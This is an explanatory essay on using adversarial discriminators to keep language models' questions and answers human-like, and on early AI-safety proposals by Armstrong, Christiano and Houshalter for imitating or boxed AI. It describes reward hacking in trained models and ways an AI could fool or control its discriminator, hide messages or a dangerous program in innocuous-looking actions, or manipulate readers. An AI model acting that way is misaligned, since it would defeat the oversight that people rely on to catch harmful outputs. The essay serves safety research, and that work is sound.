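# Keeping a model's questions and answers human-like with an adversarial discriminator, and the limits of the method

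## Why an optimised model drifts from human language, and what a discriminator is

An adversarial discriminator for a language model is a second model that estimates whether text came from people or from the language model. While the language model trains on a task, it loses part of its score each time the discriminator marks its text as machine-made. This adversarial penalty is meant to keep the model's questions and answers close to what a person might have written, even as the model gets better at the task. The technique comes from work on generating images, and a few early proposals in AI safety relied on it for systems that answer people's questions. The problem it addresses arises because developers build language models in two different stages.

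### Prediction, then reward

In the first stage of training, developers split a large body of human text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to give a high probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token from its own probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Because every target came from human text, the output resembles human text fairly closely, including its faults. Developers then usually run a shorter round of the same training, called supervised fine-tuning, on demonstrations written by experts.

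The second stage, reinforcement learning, has no target text. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with predictive training, in which the model tries to reproduce a label or the data itself. In reinforcement learning, the model's output only receives a number, the reward. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one prompt and a scoring procedure grades them. The update then makes answers graded above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable, in proportion to their distance from the average. This calculation does not use human text. Suppose a correct answer in broken English scores 1 and a wrong answer in good English scores 0. The update makes the broken English more probable, along with any other verbal habits in that answer.

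The task reward is the score a model gets for doing its job. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible sources for this score, including a reward model (a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers), a fixed rule that checks the final answer, and another language model prompted to act as judge. Each source only approximates what the designers want. For example, a judge model may give a high mark to a wrong answer because of its formatting. Earning a high task reward in a way the designers did not want is called reward hacking, and it tends to appear late in training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how training first improves answers by human standards, but later exploits the reward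 model's weaknesses and makes the answers redundant or overcautious.

### What it looks like in answers and in questions

Kuba and colleagues found a clear case of this drift in a model's answers. They had one language model play both a "challenger", which wrote instructions, and a "solver", which followed them. A reward model graded the solver's replies. With one particular reward model, the solver came to answer most requests in Python code, which scored well even when it was useless to the person asking. They fixed this by adding a second score for quality, which the original model produced from a checklist that included whether the user would understand the response.

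Answers can also move away from human usage with no such exploit in sight. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use the term language drift for this, and deliberately set aside cases such as a model that repeats one token because a sentiment classifier likes it. They have in mind usage that is new and odd but coherent on its own terms. Their mild example is a line in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which in ordinary English is "Only owners can merge". Their severe example comes from the internal reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5, where the evaluation group METR found fragments like "Ear illusions" in the middle of a programming task. (Other authors use "language drift" more loosely, as a near-synonym of reward hacking.)

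Questions also go wrong when a model writes them for a reward. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Zero, a training scheme in which a "questioner" model invents mathematics problems and a "solver" model trains on them. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree on an answer, on the theory that such a problem is neither too easy nor too hard. But a problem with a missing condition or contradictory assumptions can split the solver's answers just as a hard one can. Li and colleagues drew 200 questions from each round and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check them. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. In a longer run, it was 49.0% in the tenth. The filter that picked questions for the solver's training lowered the share further, because it also selects for disagreement.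 Only 27.64% of the questions it kept in round five were valid.

The judge was itself a language model, so the exact percentages may be off, but judging error is unlikely to explain a halving in five rounds. Training on invalid questions also lowered the solver's scores. Li and colleagues trained one solver on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The first averaged 46.54 on seven mathematics benchmarks and the second 49.91.

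Malformed questions are only one way of collecting the reward. Three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of R-Zero's filtered questions from round five. The penalty on repetition compared only the wording, so problems of the same type could avoid it by being reworded. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, found that R-Zero's questions also grew very long, and that this was the main reason they became harder. In formal mathematics, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that when they removed the component that judged a problem's quality, over 80% of the generated theorems ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or". Earlier models had similar problems. In *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, Hosking and Riedel (2019) rewarded a question generator for getting its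 questions answered correctly, and it produced "who in anglicans ?".

### How far a model can drift

The usual measure of how far a model has moved from human writing is the KL divergence between two probability distributions. It is the logarithm of the probability the first distribution gives an outcome divided by the probability the second gives it, averaged over outcomes drawn from the first.

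Suppose the right answer to a hard yes-or-no question is "yes", and people say "yes" half the time while a trained model says it 90% of the time. The KL divergence from people to the model is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if the two distributions were identical. If the model said "yes" 99% of the time, it would be about 1.61, and it grows without limit as the model's "no" becomes rarer. The order of the distributions matters, because averaging over the model's answers instead of people's would give about 0.37 in the first case and never more than 0.69, however rare "no" became.

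Sullivan and Koller define language drift as the KL divergence from human language to the model, averaged over prompts and covering both the model's written reasoning and its final answer. They prove that drift has no upper limit when training rewards only a correct final answer, because the reward does not depend on the reasoning. Drift does have a limit under supervised fine-tuning, which ties the model to a fixed set of texts that lies a fixed distance from human language. They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can reach.

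The first two results seem right and useful, though, as Sullivan and Koller say themselves, permitting drift is different from causing it. The third is weaker than it sounds, because it does not show that a capable model has to write badly. A model gets the best possible score on a task by always giving the most probable correct answer, and its divergence from people who sometimes answer otherwise is then infinite. As in the "yes" and "no" example, the divergence climbs towards infinity without any strange words appearing. Sullivan and Koller grant that all of the drift in their theorem could be in the choice of answer, though they insist that this still counts as drift. They also leave open how steeply the divergence rises on any real task.

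The limited evidence is mixed on whether keeping a model's language human-like makes it less accurate. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that penalising this made the text more readable but the model less accurate. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with small models in which rewarding accuracy alone drove language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it without reducing accuracy.

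Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift happens when a task is new to the model, so that training has to discover behaviour instead of drawing out what is already there. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems, by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, with five runs of each. They then cut each piece of reasoning short at various points and asked three other models to guess the answer from the fragment, without seeing the question. For the Llama and Gemma models, which could solve almost none of the problems before training, the reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than the reasoning from fine-tuning. For Qwen, which could already solve many of them, there was almost no difference. This fits the hypothesis, but the evidence comes from one dataset and three small models, only one of which could do the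 task at the outset.

Developers usually guard against drift by penalising the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen earlier copy of it, called the reference model. Kuba and colleagues credit this penalty with keeping their challenger from producing meaningless strings. However, it only keeps the model close to the reference model, so it helps keep the model's text human-like only to the extent that the reference model's text was. A discriminator compares the model's text with human text directly.

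### The two-player game

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in 2014 as a pair of models trained against each other. The generator produces samples. The discriminator receives a mix of real and generated samples and learns to label which is which, while the generator learns to produce samples that the discriminator labels real. Training alternates between the two. As the generator's cruder mistakes disappear, the discriminator has to rely on finer differences, which the generator then learns to remove.

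Ideally, training ends when the generator's samples follow exactly the same distribution as the real ones. Shown equal numbers of each, even the best possible discriminator would then give every sample a 50% chance of being real, and further training would not help it. In practice, the two models may oscillate, or the generator may settle on a handful of outputs that happen to pass as real. If the generator also earns a task reward, that reward may favour text that people seldom write, and training then ends in some compromise between earning the reward and fooling the discriminator.

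In this method, the generator is the language model, and the real samples are the human sample, a collection of questions and answers that people wrote. Passing corrections from the discriminator back to the generator is harder for text than for images. An image is a grid of numbers, so one can calculate how the discriminator's output would change if a pixel were slightly brighter, and pass that derivative back through the generator as an exact correction. A language model picks discrete tokens, with no intermediate values between "dog" and "cat", so the chain of derivatives breaks where the model samples.

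Using the discriminator's verdict as a reward avoids the need for these derivatives. The model writes a complete text, the discriminator estimates how likely it is to be human, and a formula turns that estimate into a bonus or a penalty. Reinforcement learning then makes the texts that score well more probable, as it does with the task reward. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a model that plays chords to a live melody. When rewarded for harmony alone, the model kept repeating a few safe chords. A discriminator trained alongside it on real chord sequences easily detected the repetition and gave it low scores. Chords are tokens too, so the same method can be applied to prose, though success in music only suggests that it might work there. The drawback is that the model gets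 one number for a whole text, with no indication of which word made it seem machine-written.

### Human-like, understandable, true

Here, a text is human-like if it is likely to occur in the human sample. This is easily confused with being understandable to a person, and both are easily confused with being true or safe. Sullivan and Koller wanted to know how far the reasoning had drifted from human language, but they measured how well other models could follow it. That is a sensible substitute when drift can't be measured directly, but how well models follow a text may not reflect how far it has drifted.

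The line about merges being "owner-gated" is one such case, because a programmer can work out what it means but few would write it. Human-like text can also be hard to understand. Bilingual people often switch languages mid-sentence, as Sullivan and Koller point out, so a passage that is half English and half Chinese may be human-like and still confuse a reader who knows only one of the two.

A well-posed question does not guarantee a correct answer. By R-Zero's tenth round, about half of the questions were still valid, but among those, the answer that most of the solver's attempts agreed on was correct only 2.06% of the time. On hard problems, human-likeness and truth may even conflict. In the example above, people are wrong half the time, so a model that matched them perfectly would be too. The model that is right nine times in ten says "yes" more often than people do, so a good discriminator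 would score each "yes" as slightly less likely to be human. Human-likeness does not ensure safety either, since people write plenty of harmful advice in fluent prose.

This kind of discriminator only compares text with other text, so the penalty directly affects only how human-like the model's text is. It makes answers clearer or more truthful only to the extent that the human sample is clear and truthful where the model's text is not.

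## The first proposals: an answering system that must pass for a human

In 2015 and 2016, several people proposed on blogs and forums that an AI system would be safer if it had to pass for a human. None of them ran an experiment. They were concerned with systems far more capable than any that existed, whose answers might manipulate the reader or set off something destructive. People seldom write such answers, so having to pass for a human would discourage the system from giving them. The proposals differ mainly in whether the system is also rewarded for solving the problem.

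### From a hidden human to a judged answer

In *The AI, the best human advisor* (July 2015), Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI sealed in a box with a whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a person's mind. Either the AI or the emulation sends a single message out of the box. The AI aims to leave as little evidence as possible that anyone switched it on, so its best course is to send what the emulation would have sent.

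That would be no more useful than asking the emulation, so Armstrong added an exception. Suppose the users want advice that will earn them ten million dollars in a year. The emulation has perhaps a 0.1% chance of giving advice that good, while the AI is almost certain to. If the users get rich, that alone favours the AI as the source by about 1,000 to 1. Armstrong lets the AI disregard this one piece of evidence. It then needs a message that will make the users rich and that the emulation might also have sent, with a probability of at least 0.01%. He thought this ruled out hidden code that would start a world takeover, because a sensible person with three weeks to think would almost never send any.

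*Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (Armstrong, October 2015) dropped the emulation. It had served only as a believable alternative source for the message, and a chatbot with a large stock of human replies could do that for short messages. The odds would also be easier to calculate. For some questions, Armstrong added, the AI could pick from a fixed list. The change has a drawback that he does not discuss. The emulation was a sensible person whom the users could tell not to do anything crazy, whereas a chatbot has no such judgement. The fact that a chatbot might have produced a message is therefore weaker evidence that the message is harmless.

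Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under the October post that it would be more natural for the AI to try to produce an output that an evaluator couldn't distinguish from a person's. Armstrong's AI had to make the whole resulting state of the world indistinguishable, and Christiano could see no purpose for this except to prevent side effects. He doubted it would work, but suggested a more direct way to attempt it.

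Under his plan, the operators use the AI's output as intended 96% of the time and run each of four tests 1% of the time. In the first test they leave the AI off, and in the second they run it and shred its output. Nobody sees an output in either test, so any difference an observer detects must come from running the AI. In the last two tests the AI and a person both produce an output, and an evaluator sees only the AI's in one and only the person's in the other. The operators then shred both outputs. The AI receives one penalty based on how easily the observer can tell the first two tests apart, and a second, effectively adversarial penalty based on how easily the evaluator can tell the last two apart.

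### When the machine cannot copy the person

Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* that imitation itself has a serious flaw. The post is one of three connected posts in the index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* on Arbital, a site for explanatory articles. Suppose a person is showing a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock the pile over just as the person does.

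The robot's best imitation of the person is to fail every time. Given equal numbers of human and robot attempts, a discriminator can identify every attempt from its speed if the robot always succeeds slowly, because the person never does. If the robot always fails, the discriminator does best to label every failure "robot". It is then wrong about the person's occasional failures, and its accuracy falls to 97.5%. So a robot trained only to pass for the person would give up stacking altogether to lower the discriminator's accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, even though users want the slow success. The KL divergence from the robot to the person ranks the options in the same way, at about 3.0 if the robot always fails and infinity if it ever succeeds slowly.

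The obvious alternative to imitation is to have a person rate the system's actions and train it to maximise the rating. Christiano thought this suited systems too weak to fool the rater, while imitation suited systems strong enough to imitate people well. But a real system might be able to manipulate people and not imitate them, and he wrote *Mimicry and meeting halfway* for this case. It probably dates from around the time of Armstrong's October post, since Ryan Carey linked to it in a comment there.

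### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

In Christiano's scheme, Hugh is a person, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that acts as the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanation of a given clarity, and Eva guesses which attempt is whose. Eva scores 1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one. Arthur gets the opposite score, so it is rewarded only for passing for Hugh, not for doing the task.

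Hugh has no numerical score. He must always complete the task, and within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur. In an ordinary GAN, the real samples stay the same however badly the generator copies them. Here, Hugh produces the real samples, and he looks for a way of doing the task that the machine can manage too. In the block example, Hugh would start taking ten seconds, so Eva could no longer identify the robot by its speed and would accept its slow successes as human.

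*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the third of Christiano's posts, has a similar example from a video game. It starts from a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, in which a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's play from a program's, and the program learns to play so that the classifier labels its play as the expert's. Suppose the expert sometimes collects a star, which the program cannot learn to do. The classifier may learn the rule that whoever collects a star is human. The program then focuses on trying to collect stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the expert in some other way. Christiano proposes that the expert look at what the classifier has learned and stop collecting stars, so that the classifier learns a new rule.

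Hugh can only do this if he knows how Eva tells Arthur apart from him. If Eva is a simple weighted sum of features, he might read the weights directly. For a more complex Eva, Christiano suggests detailed feedback that lets Hugh learn by trial and error, a more transparent model, or training Eva to explain her judgements. Hugh might also need other AI systems to help him act like Arthur. This is a lot to ask. An adversarial penalty with a fixed human sample has no equivalent, so if the sample contains only fast successes, nobody adds slow ones.

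Christiano expected that once the system was in use, it would usually carry out the action Arthur chose without a demonstration from Hugh. Occasionally, at random or when another system flagged a possible mistake, the process would pause before the action took effect. Hugh would study the situation and ask Eva how she was likely to judge, while neither of them could see Arthur's choice. Hugh would then produce his own action, and Eva would have to say which of the two was his. Since Arthur could not know in advance which actions would be tested, he would have to choose each one as if it might be.

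### What Hugh and Arthur can both do

The scheme can only teach Arthur tasks that lie within what Christiano calls the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which is narrower than the set of tasks both can do. Suppose the task is to cross a room, and Hugh can only walk while Arthur can only crawl. Both can get across, but Eva can tell them apart by how they move, because neither can imitate the other. Crossing the room is therefore outside their intersection, though it would be inside if Hugh could learn to crawl.

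More exactly, the intersection can achieve a task if Eva cannot learn to divide the ways of achieving it into a "Hugh" set and an "Arthur" set, where Hugh can't use any way in Arthur's set and Arthur can't use any in Hugh's. Christiano reaches this definition by asking what must be true if training fails. He assumes that the game settles down and that Eva can tell success from failure. If Arthur still can't do the task, Eva can tell him apart from Hugh, who always does it. She therefore attributes some of the possible ways of succeeding to Hugh and the rest to Arthur. If Arthur could have found a way in Hugh's set, he would have used it to fool her, and if Hugh could have found one in Arthur's set, he would have switched to it. So neither can use the other's set, which means the task lies outside the intersection.

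The argument works if its assumptions hold, but it depends heavily on how much Eva can observe. If she saw only a photograph of each player on the far side of the room, she couldn't tell walking from crawling, and the intersection could cross the room. A less observant Eva therefore lets Arthur learn more tasks, but also gives him more ways to differ from Hugh unnoticed. The argument also makes the strong assumption that the game settles down, which GANs often fail to do.

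Arthur also can't learn to do better than Hugh this way. Christiano hoped to overcome this limit by giving Hugh AI assistants, so that each new system would imitate a person working with earlier systems. He was less sure that this would work here than in his other proposals.

### Does Arthur have a reason to avoid catastrophe?

Christiano's main safety claim is that only Hugh, of everything in the game, optimises for effects on the world. A system that earns a reward when its users get rich, or when they approve of its answer, can gain by changing the world or the users' minds. Arthur's score depends only on Eva's guess, and during a test she guesses before anyone carries out his action, so a disaster that the action later caused could not raise his score.

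However, Eva's guess is an event in the world, so a capable enough Arthur might find a way to control it. In Christiano's scheme, pausing before Arthur's action takes effect removes most of this danger, because the action can then affect Eva only when she examines it. An action that exploited a fault in her judgement would still be rewarded. One commenter on a later proposal suggested making the judge a calculation that the AI being judged runs itself, so that it would have no outside reward channel to seize.

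Christiano then makes the stronger claim that "Arthur's only incentive is to avoid catastrophic consequences". He reasons that Hugh is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva is intelligent enough to recognise catastrophic consequences, she can treat them as a sign that the decision was Arthur's. Taken literally, the claim is false, because Arthur also has an incentive to match Hugh's style, speed and anything else Eva might notice. Christiano presumably means that Arthur has a reason to avoid catastrophes and no reason to cause them.

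Even that does not follow if Eva can miss a danger. Suppose Arthur has two plans. One is harmless but clumsy, and Eva would mistake it for Hugh's 20% of the time. The other would end in disaster, but she would mistake it for Hugh's 45% of the time because it reads like his work and she does not see the danger. Arthur's expected score is −0.6 for the first plan and −0.1 for the second, so he chooses the second. The scheme rewards him for choosing the disastrous plan even though the disaster itself does not raise his score.

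The conclusion also fails when Eva recognises every danger but already has an easier way to identify Arthur. If he can only crawl, she is always right, and he scores −1 whether or not he does something catastrophic. Christiano's backup is to reject any action that Eva thinks is probably Arthur's. This would prevent the catastrophe, but it would also reject everything else Arthur does. In the example of the two plans, it might not help at all, since a cut-off at 40% would reject the harmless plan and let the dangerous one through.

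So the argument holds when Arthur can do the task while passing for Hugh, and when Eva notices every catastrophe. Otherwise, Christiano can still make the weaker claim that nobody in the game is trying to cause a catastrophe. That claim seems to me the more valuable part of the proposal, and it depends on Arthur having no goal except to pass for Hugh.

A commenter called jessicata had already found a related gap in Armstrong's July proposal. Suppose an AI decides every minute whether to trade a stock, and another computer records each trade as a 1 and each pause as a 0, then runs the record as a program once it has a million digits. A person might make any one of these choices with a probability near 50%. But the AI could make its choices spell out a dangerous AI program, which a person would essentially never do by chance. Armstrong accepted the point and said the fixes he could think of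 were kludges. An evaluator who judges actions one at a time, as Eva does, could miss this too. Arthur has no motive to write such a program, but an AI with a further goal might have one.

### Rewarding the solution as well

*The AI That Pretends To Be Human*, by the LessWrong user Houshalter (2016), gives the AI such a goal. The AI must first produce a solution with a better than 50% chance of being acceptable, and it stops improving the solution at that threshold. It must also convince a second AI that a person wrote the answer. The second AI estimates how likely that is assuming the answer is correct, so the first AI isn't penalized for solving a problem most people would find hard. Of the early proposals, this is the closest to a task reward combined with an adversarial penalty, though a task reward usually has no point at which the model may stop.

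Houshalter expected the second AI to catch manipulation, ideas that harm whoever reads them, and smaller AI programs hidden in the output. He compared its task to judging whether a tool was made by a chimpanzee or a human impostor. A steel spear or a sharp rock tied to a stick with a neat knot is obviously beyond a chimpanzee, but a slightly sharpened stick passes. He would give the second AI more computing power to keep the first from outwitting it. Commenters objected that hiding a message can be far easier than finding one.

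One reader asked how the second AI would have judged AlphaGo, the Go program that had recently beaten a professional player, if the first AI had produced it in a day. Houshalter replied that AlphaGo used no radically new methods and was well within human ability. That is a fair answer about AlphaGo, but the reader was more interested in inventions that surprise everyone. A strict judge would probably reject such an invention, because it looks unlikely to be human until some person makes it. Houshalter suggested comparing the AI with a person who had a year to work on the problem, but this helps only if the second AI can estimate what such a person would write.

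One long reply, apparently by Christiano since the writer refers to his own work on the subject, argues that the first goal is unnecessary. If the second AI compares answers only with those of people who succeeded, the first AI already has to succeed to pass. If people almost never solve the problem, the technique won't produce a good answer anyway. Dropping the goal also removes a source of pressure towards behaviour that the second AI might fail to detect. This seems right if the second AI can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. If it can't, a fluent wrong answer will pass, and without the first goal nothing else pushes the first AI to be correct.

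### Checking a Sudoku

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* deals with the case closest to a language model answering questions. The aim is to train a system on a set of questions that a person has answered, so that its answers resemble the person's. The page compares adversarial training with training the system to give the person's actual answers a high probability, and credits the adversarial method with two advantages.

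The first is that it can reveal when the imitation is bad. Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given and the system cannot. The discriminator does not have to solve a puzzle to notice. It only has to check that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that the answer keeps the digits printed in the puzzle. A grid that fails this check must be the system's. The second is that whenever a system could imitate the person efficiently, it could get a good score by doing so. This means that a good strategy exists, though training may not find it. (The page also lists a disadvantage, that the system may differ from people in important ways that are hard to detect, such as messages hidden in images.)

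Sudoku is an especially favourable example because checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, and because the people in the example never fail. If they solved only 80% of the puzzles, a wrong grid would suggest but not prove that the system wrote it, and a system that failed 20% of the time in the same way would pass. Most questions people ask have no such quick check. To mark down a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together, the discriminator would need some information about the medicines, unless the wording showed that the answer came from the system. Questions written by a model raise the same problem, since an invalid one like R-Zero's can be worded just like a valid one.

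## How a classifier's score becomes a penalty

The early proposals didn't specify how much to penalize a system for being recognizable as an AI. Houshalter's AI had two goals but no rule for weighing one against the other, and Christiano's Arthur had only one goal. Training requires an exact number for each text, because the update depends only on that number. Developers derive it from the discriminator's estimate with a short calculation. Several versions of this calculation exist, and they differ greatly in how much task reward is needed to outweigh the penalty.

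### The best possible discriminator

Let p be a text's probability under the human sample and q its probability under the model. For answers, both probabilities are conditional on the question. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and model texts and outputs D, its estimate of the probability that a human wrote the text. Its training score is ln D for each human text and ln(1 − D) for each model text. Both scores are at most zero, and they fall steeply as D approaches 0 for a human text or 1 for a model text.

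Return to the yes-or-no question that people answer "yes" half the time and the model answers "yes" 90% of the time. When the answer is "yes", the discriminator's expected score is proportional to 0.5 ln D + 0.9 ln(1 − D). Raising D slightly improves the first term at a rate of 0.5/D and worsens the second at a rate of 0.9/(1 − D). The rates balance when D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.36. For any text, the same reasoning gives

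D = p/(p + q),

which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, prove is the best that any discriminator can do against a fixed generator. The answer "no", which the model underuses, gets 0.83.

The formula assumes that the discriminator can set its estimate for each text separately. A real network scores new texts by their resemblance to its training texts, so it only approximates p/(p + q), and the approximation may be poor for rare texts.

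Dividing D by 1 − D gives the density ratio p/q. Its logarithm is about −0.59 for "yes" and 1.61 for "no". The average over the model's own answers is 0.9 × (−0.59) + 0.1 × 1.61, or −0.37. For any p and q, this average is minus the KL divergence from the model to people, because the divergence is defined as the average of ln(q/p) over the model's outputs. The discriminator is useful because a classifier trained on a sample of human texts can estimate how far the model is from them, even though the sample doesn't include the texts' probabilities.

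The discriminator's log ratio penalizes a model heavily for adding things that people never say, but only slightly for dropping things that they do say. Sullivan and Koller define language drift using the divergence in the opposite direction, which grows without limit as a model drops things that people say. The discriminator's direction is probably the better one for safety, though it allows some loss of variety.

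A constant added to every score makes no difference when the model's answers to a prompt are compared only with each other. If the discriminator were trained on nine machine texts for every human one, the log ratio would fall by ln 9 for every text, without affecting training. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a discriminator trained on pairs to score the genuine answer to a prompt above the model's. In that paper, a stronger language model wrote the answers treated as genuine. The best such score is the log density ratio plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If the genuine source gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the model does the reverse, A's best score exceeds B's by ln 16, or about 2.77. The distillation system in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language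 Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score of this kind directly as its reward.

### Adding the task reward

Let R be the task reward for a text and λ (lambda) a positive number that sets the weight of the adversarial penalty. The model's total score for a text is R + λ ln(p/q), and training tries to raise the average of this total over the texts the model writes. Since the average of ln(p/q) is minus a KL divergence, the objective is

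average task reward − λ × (KL divergence from the model to the human sample).

The best model for this objective has an exact form. Write R as λ ln(exp(R/λ)), so that a text's total becomes λ ln(p · exp(R/λ)/q). The quantities p · exp(R/λ) don't sum to one across all texts, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a new probability distribution,

q* = p · exp(R/λ)/Z.

The total for a text, written in terms of q*, is λ ln Z + λ ln(q*/q). Its average over the model's texts is λ ln Z minus λ times the KL divergence from the model to q*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the objective is highest when the model's distribution is q*. The same algebra applies to the KL penalty to a reference model if the reference model's probabilities replace p.

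The optimum is the human distribution with each text's probability multiplied by exp(R/λ) and then rescaled. It gives some probability to every text in the human sample and none to a text that people never write, whatever its task reward.

The penalty depends on q, so it changes as the model does, but reinforcement learning treats the discriminator's score as fixed within each update. This is harmless for the log ratio, because the omitted term averages to zero, as long as the discriminator catches up with the model before the next update. If the discriminator stopped learning, each text would have a fixed total score, and the model would do best to write the highest-scoring text every time.

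### Four answers

Suppose a question has only four possible answers. People give the first 60% of the time, the second 30%, the third 9.99% and the fourth 0.01%. Their task rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 10, respectively. The fourth might be an exploit that the scoring procedure overrates, or advice that works by manipulating the reader. The table shows how often the best model gives each answer at two values of λ.

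| Answer | Human share | Task reward | Model's share, λ = 1 | Model's share, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 1 | 20% | 44% |
| Second | 30% | 2 | 28% | 36% |
| Third | 9.99% | 3 | 25% | 20% |
| Fourth | 0.01% | 10 | 27% | 0.65% |

At λ = 1, the model gives the fourth answer about 2,700 times as often as people do, even though the discriminator correctly assigns a 99.96% probability that this answer came from a machine. The answer gets a task reward of 10 and a penalty of 7.9, for a total of about 2.1. The other three answers also total 2.1, because at the optimum the model can't raise its total by shifting from one answer to another.

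Doubling λ cuts the fourth answer's share by a factor of about 42. Raising λ further, to 10, undoes nearly all of the effect of training on the task, leaving an average task reward of 1.55, compared with 1.50 for people. Even then, the model gives the fourth answer about twice as often as people do.

Only the ratio of R to λ matters, so no value of λ is strict or lenient in itself. This makes λ hard to choose, because developers set it before they know what rewards the model will find. As the model gets better at earning the task reward, the reward can outweigh larger penalties for unusual answers. If the model discovered a version of the fourth answer worth 20 instead of 10, equally rare among people, its share at λ = 2 would rise from 0.65% to 49%.

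Armstrong's boxed AI had a fixed limit instead of a penalty. It could send any message that the emulated person had at least a 0.01% chance of sending. That limit would barely admit the fourth answer and would exclude anything rarer, however high its reward. Christiano's backup, which rejects anything Eva thinks is probably Arthur's, is also a fixed limit. Applied to the model trained at λ = 1, it would block both the fourth answer and the third, because the model overuses the third enough for the discriminator to rate it only 29% likely to be human.

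### Three versions of the penalty

Three common ways to turn D into a reward are ln D, −ln(1 − D), and their sum, the log ratio ln(D/(1 − D)). All three rise with D and, without a task reward, lead to an exact match with the human sample. Their results differ when a task reward favors less human-like text, mainly because of how they score text that is certain to be machine-made.

The last two columns below extend the four-answer example to each version, assuming a perfect discriminator that keeps up with the model. As before, every answer the model still gives must have the same total, c. With −ln(1 − D), an answer's probability is therefore p/(exp((c − R)/λ) − 1). With ln D, it is p · (exp((R − c)/λ) − 1), or zero if R is below c.

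| Reward | Certainly machine-made | Undecidable (D = 0.5) | Certainly human | Fourth answer, λ = 1 | Fourth answer, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln D | −∞ | −0.69 | 0 | 48% | 1.3% |
| ln(D/(1 − D)) | −∞ | 0 | +∞ | 27% | 0.65% |
| −ln(1 − D) | 0 | 0.69 | +∞ | 99.97% | 98.5% |

With −ln(1 − D), the lowest possible score is 0. A model that switches from an answer the discriminator can't classify to one it is certain is machine-made therefore loses only 0.69, and at λ = 1 any task gain above 0.69 outweighs that loss. The fourth answer offers a gain of at least 7, so the model gives it almost every time. The other answers still appear occasionally because their scores rise as the model uses them less. Holding the fourth answer to 0.65%, as the log ratio does at λ = 2, would require a λ of about 12 with this score.

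The ln D version has no lower bound, so it limits the fourth answer fairly well. But an underused answer can never score above 0, so nothing pushes the model to use it more, and at λ = 1 the model stops giving the most common human answer.

When Goodfellow and colleagues trained their first networks, they noticed that the discriminator confidently rejects the generator's poor early samples, which leaves −ln(1 − D) almost flat near its floor of zero. They suggested having the generator maximise ln D instead. The flatness matters for reinforcement learning too. If D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a text is human, rises from 0.01% to 1%, −ln(1 − D) rises by only 0.01, while ln D rises by 4.6.

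### What this implies for safety claims

The early proposals relied on people almost never writing catastrophic answers. When a model is also trained with a task reward, the formula for q* limits how much more often than people it can give such answers. If the task reward always lies between 0 and 1, then exp(R/λ) is at most exp(1/λ) and Z is at least 1, so the trained model gives any kind of answer at most exp(1/λ) times as often as people do. This limit is 2.7 times at λ = 1 and about 22,000 times at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, a kind of answer that people give once in a billion times could turn up once in 45,000.

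This is a guarantee if its assumptions hold, and it covers harms nobody thought to look for. It needs a limit on the task reward, a λ that is not too small relative to that limit, and a penalty in the form of the log ratio. It also needs a discriminator that is accurate about very rare answers, which is much harder to get. In a sample of 1,000 human answers, the fourth answer from the example would be missing about 90% of the time. The discriminator would then have no direct evidence on whether people give it once in 10,000 answers or never. At λ = 1, the penalty should be 7.9 in the first case and infinite in the second.

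With −ln(1 − D), no such guarantee exists even for a perfect discriminator. Suppose that every answer people give to some question earns 0, and that a string no person would ever write earns 1. The best model never writes that string under the log ratio, but under −ln(1 − D) at λ = 1 it does so 42% of the time, even though the discriminator identifies it every time. Such strings are sure to disappear only if no possible task gain exceeds 0.69λ. Wu and colleagues' music system adds −ln(1 − D) to its task reward, which seems reasonable when the worst outcome is a dull accompaniment. But unless the task rewards are known to be small, a developer could not rely on this version to claim that a model will not produce a certain kind of text.

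### Imitating sequences of actions

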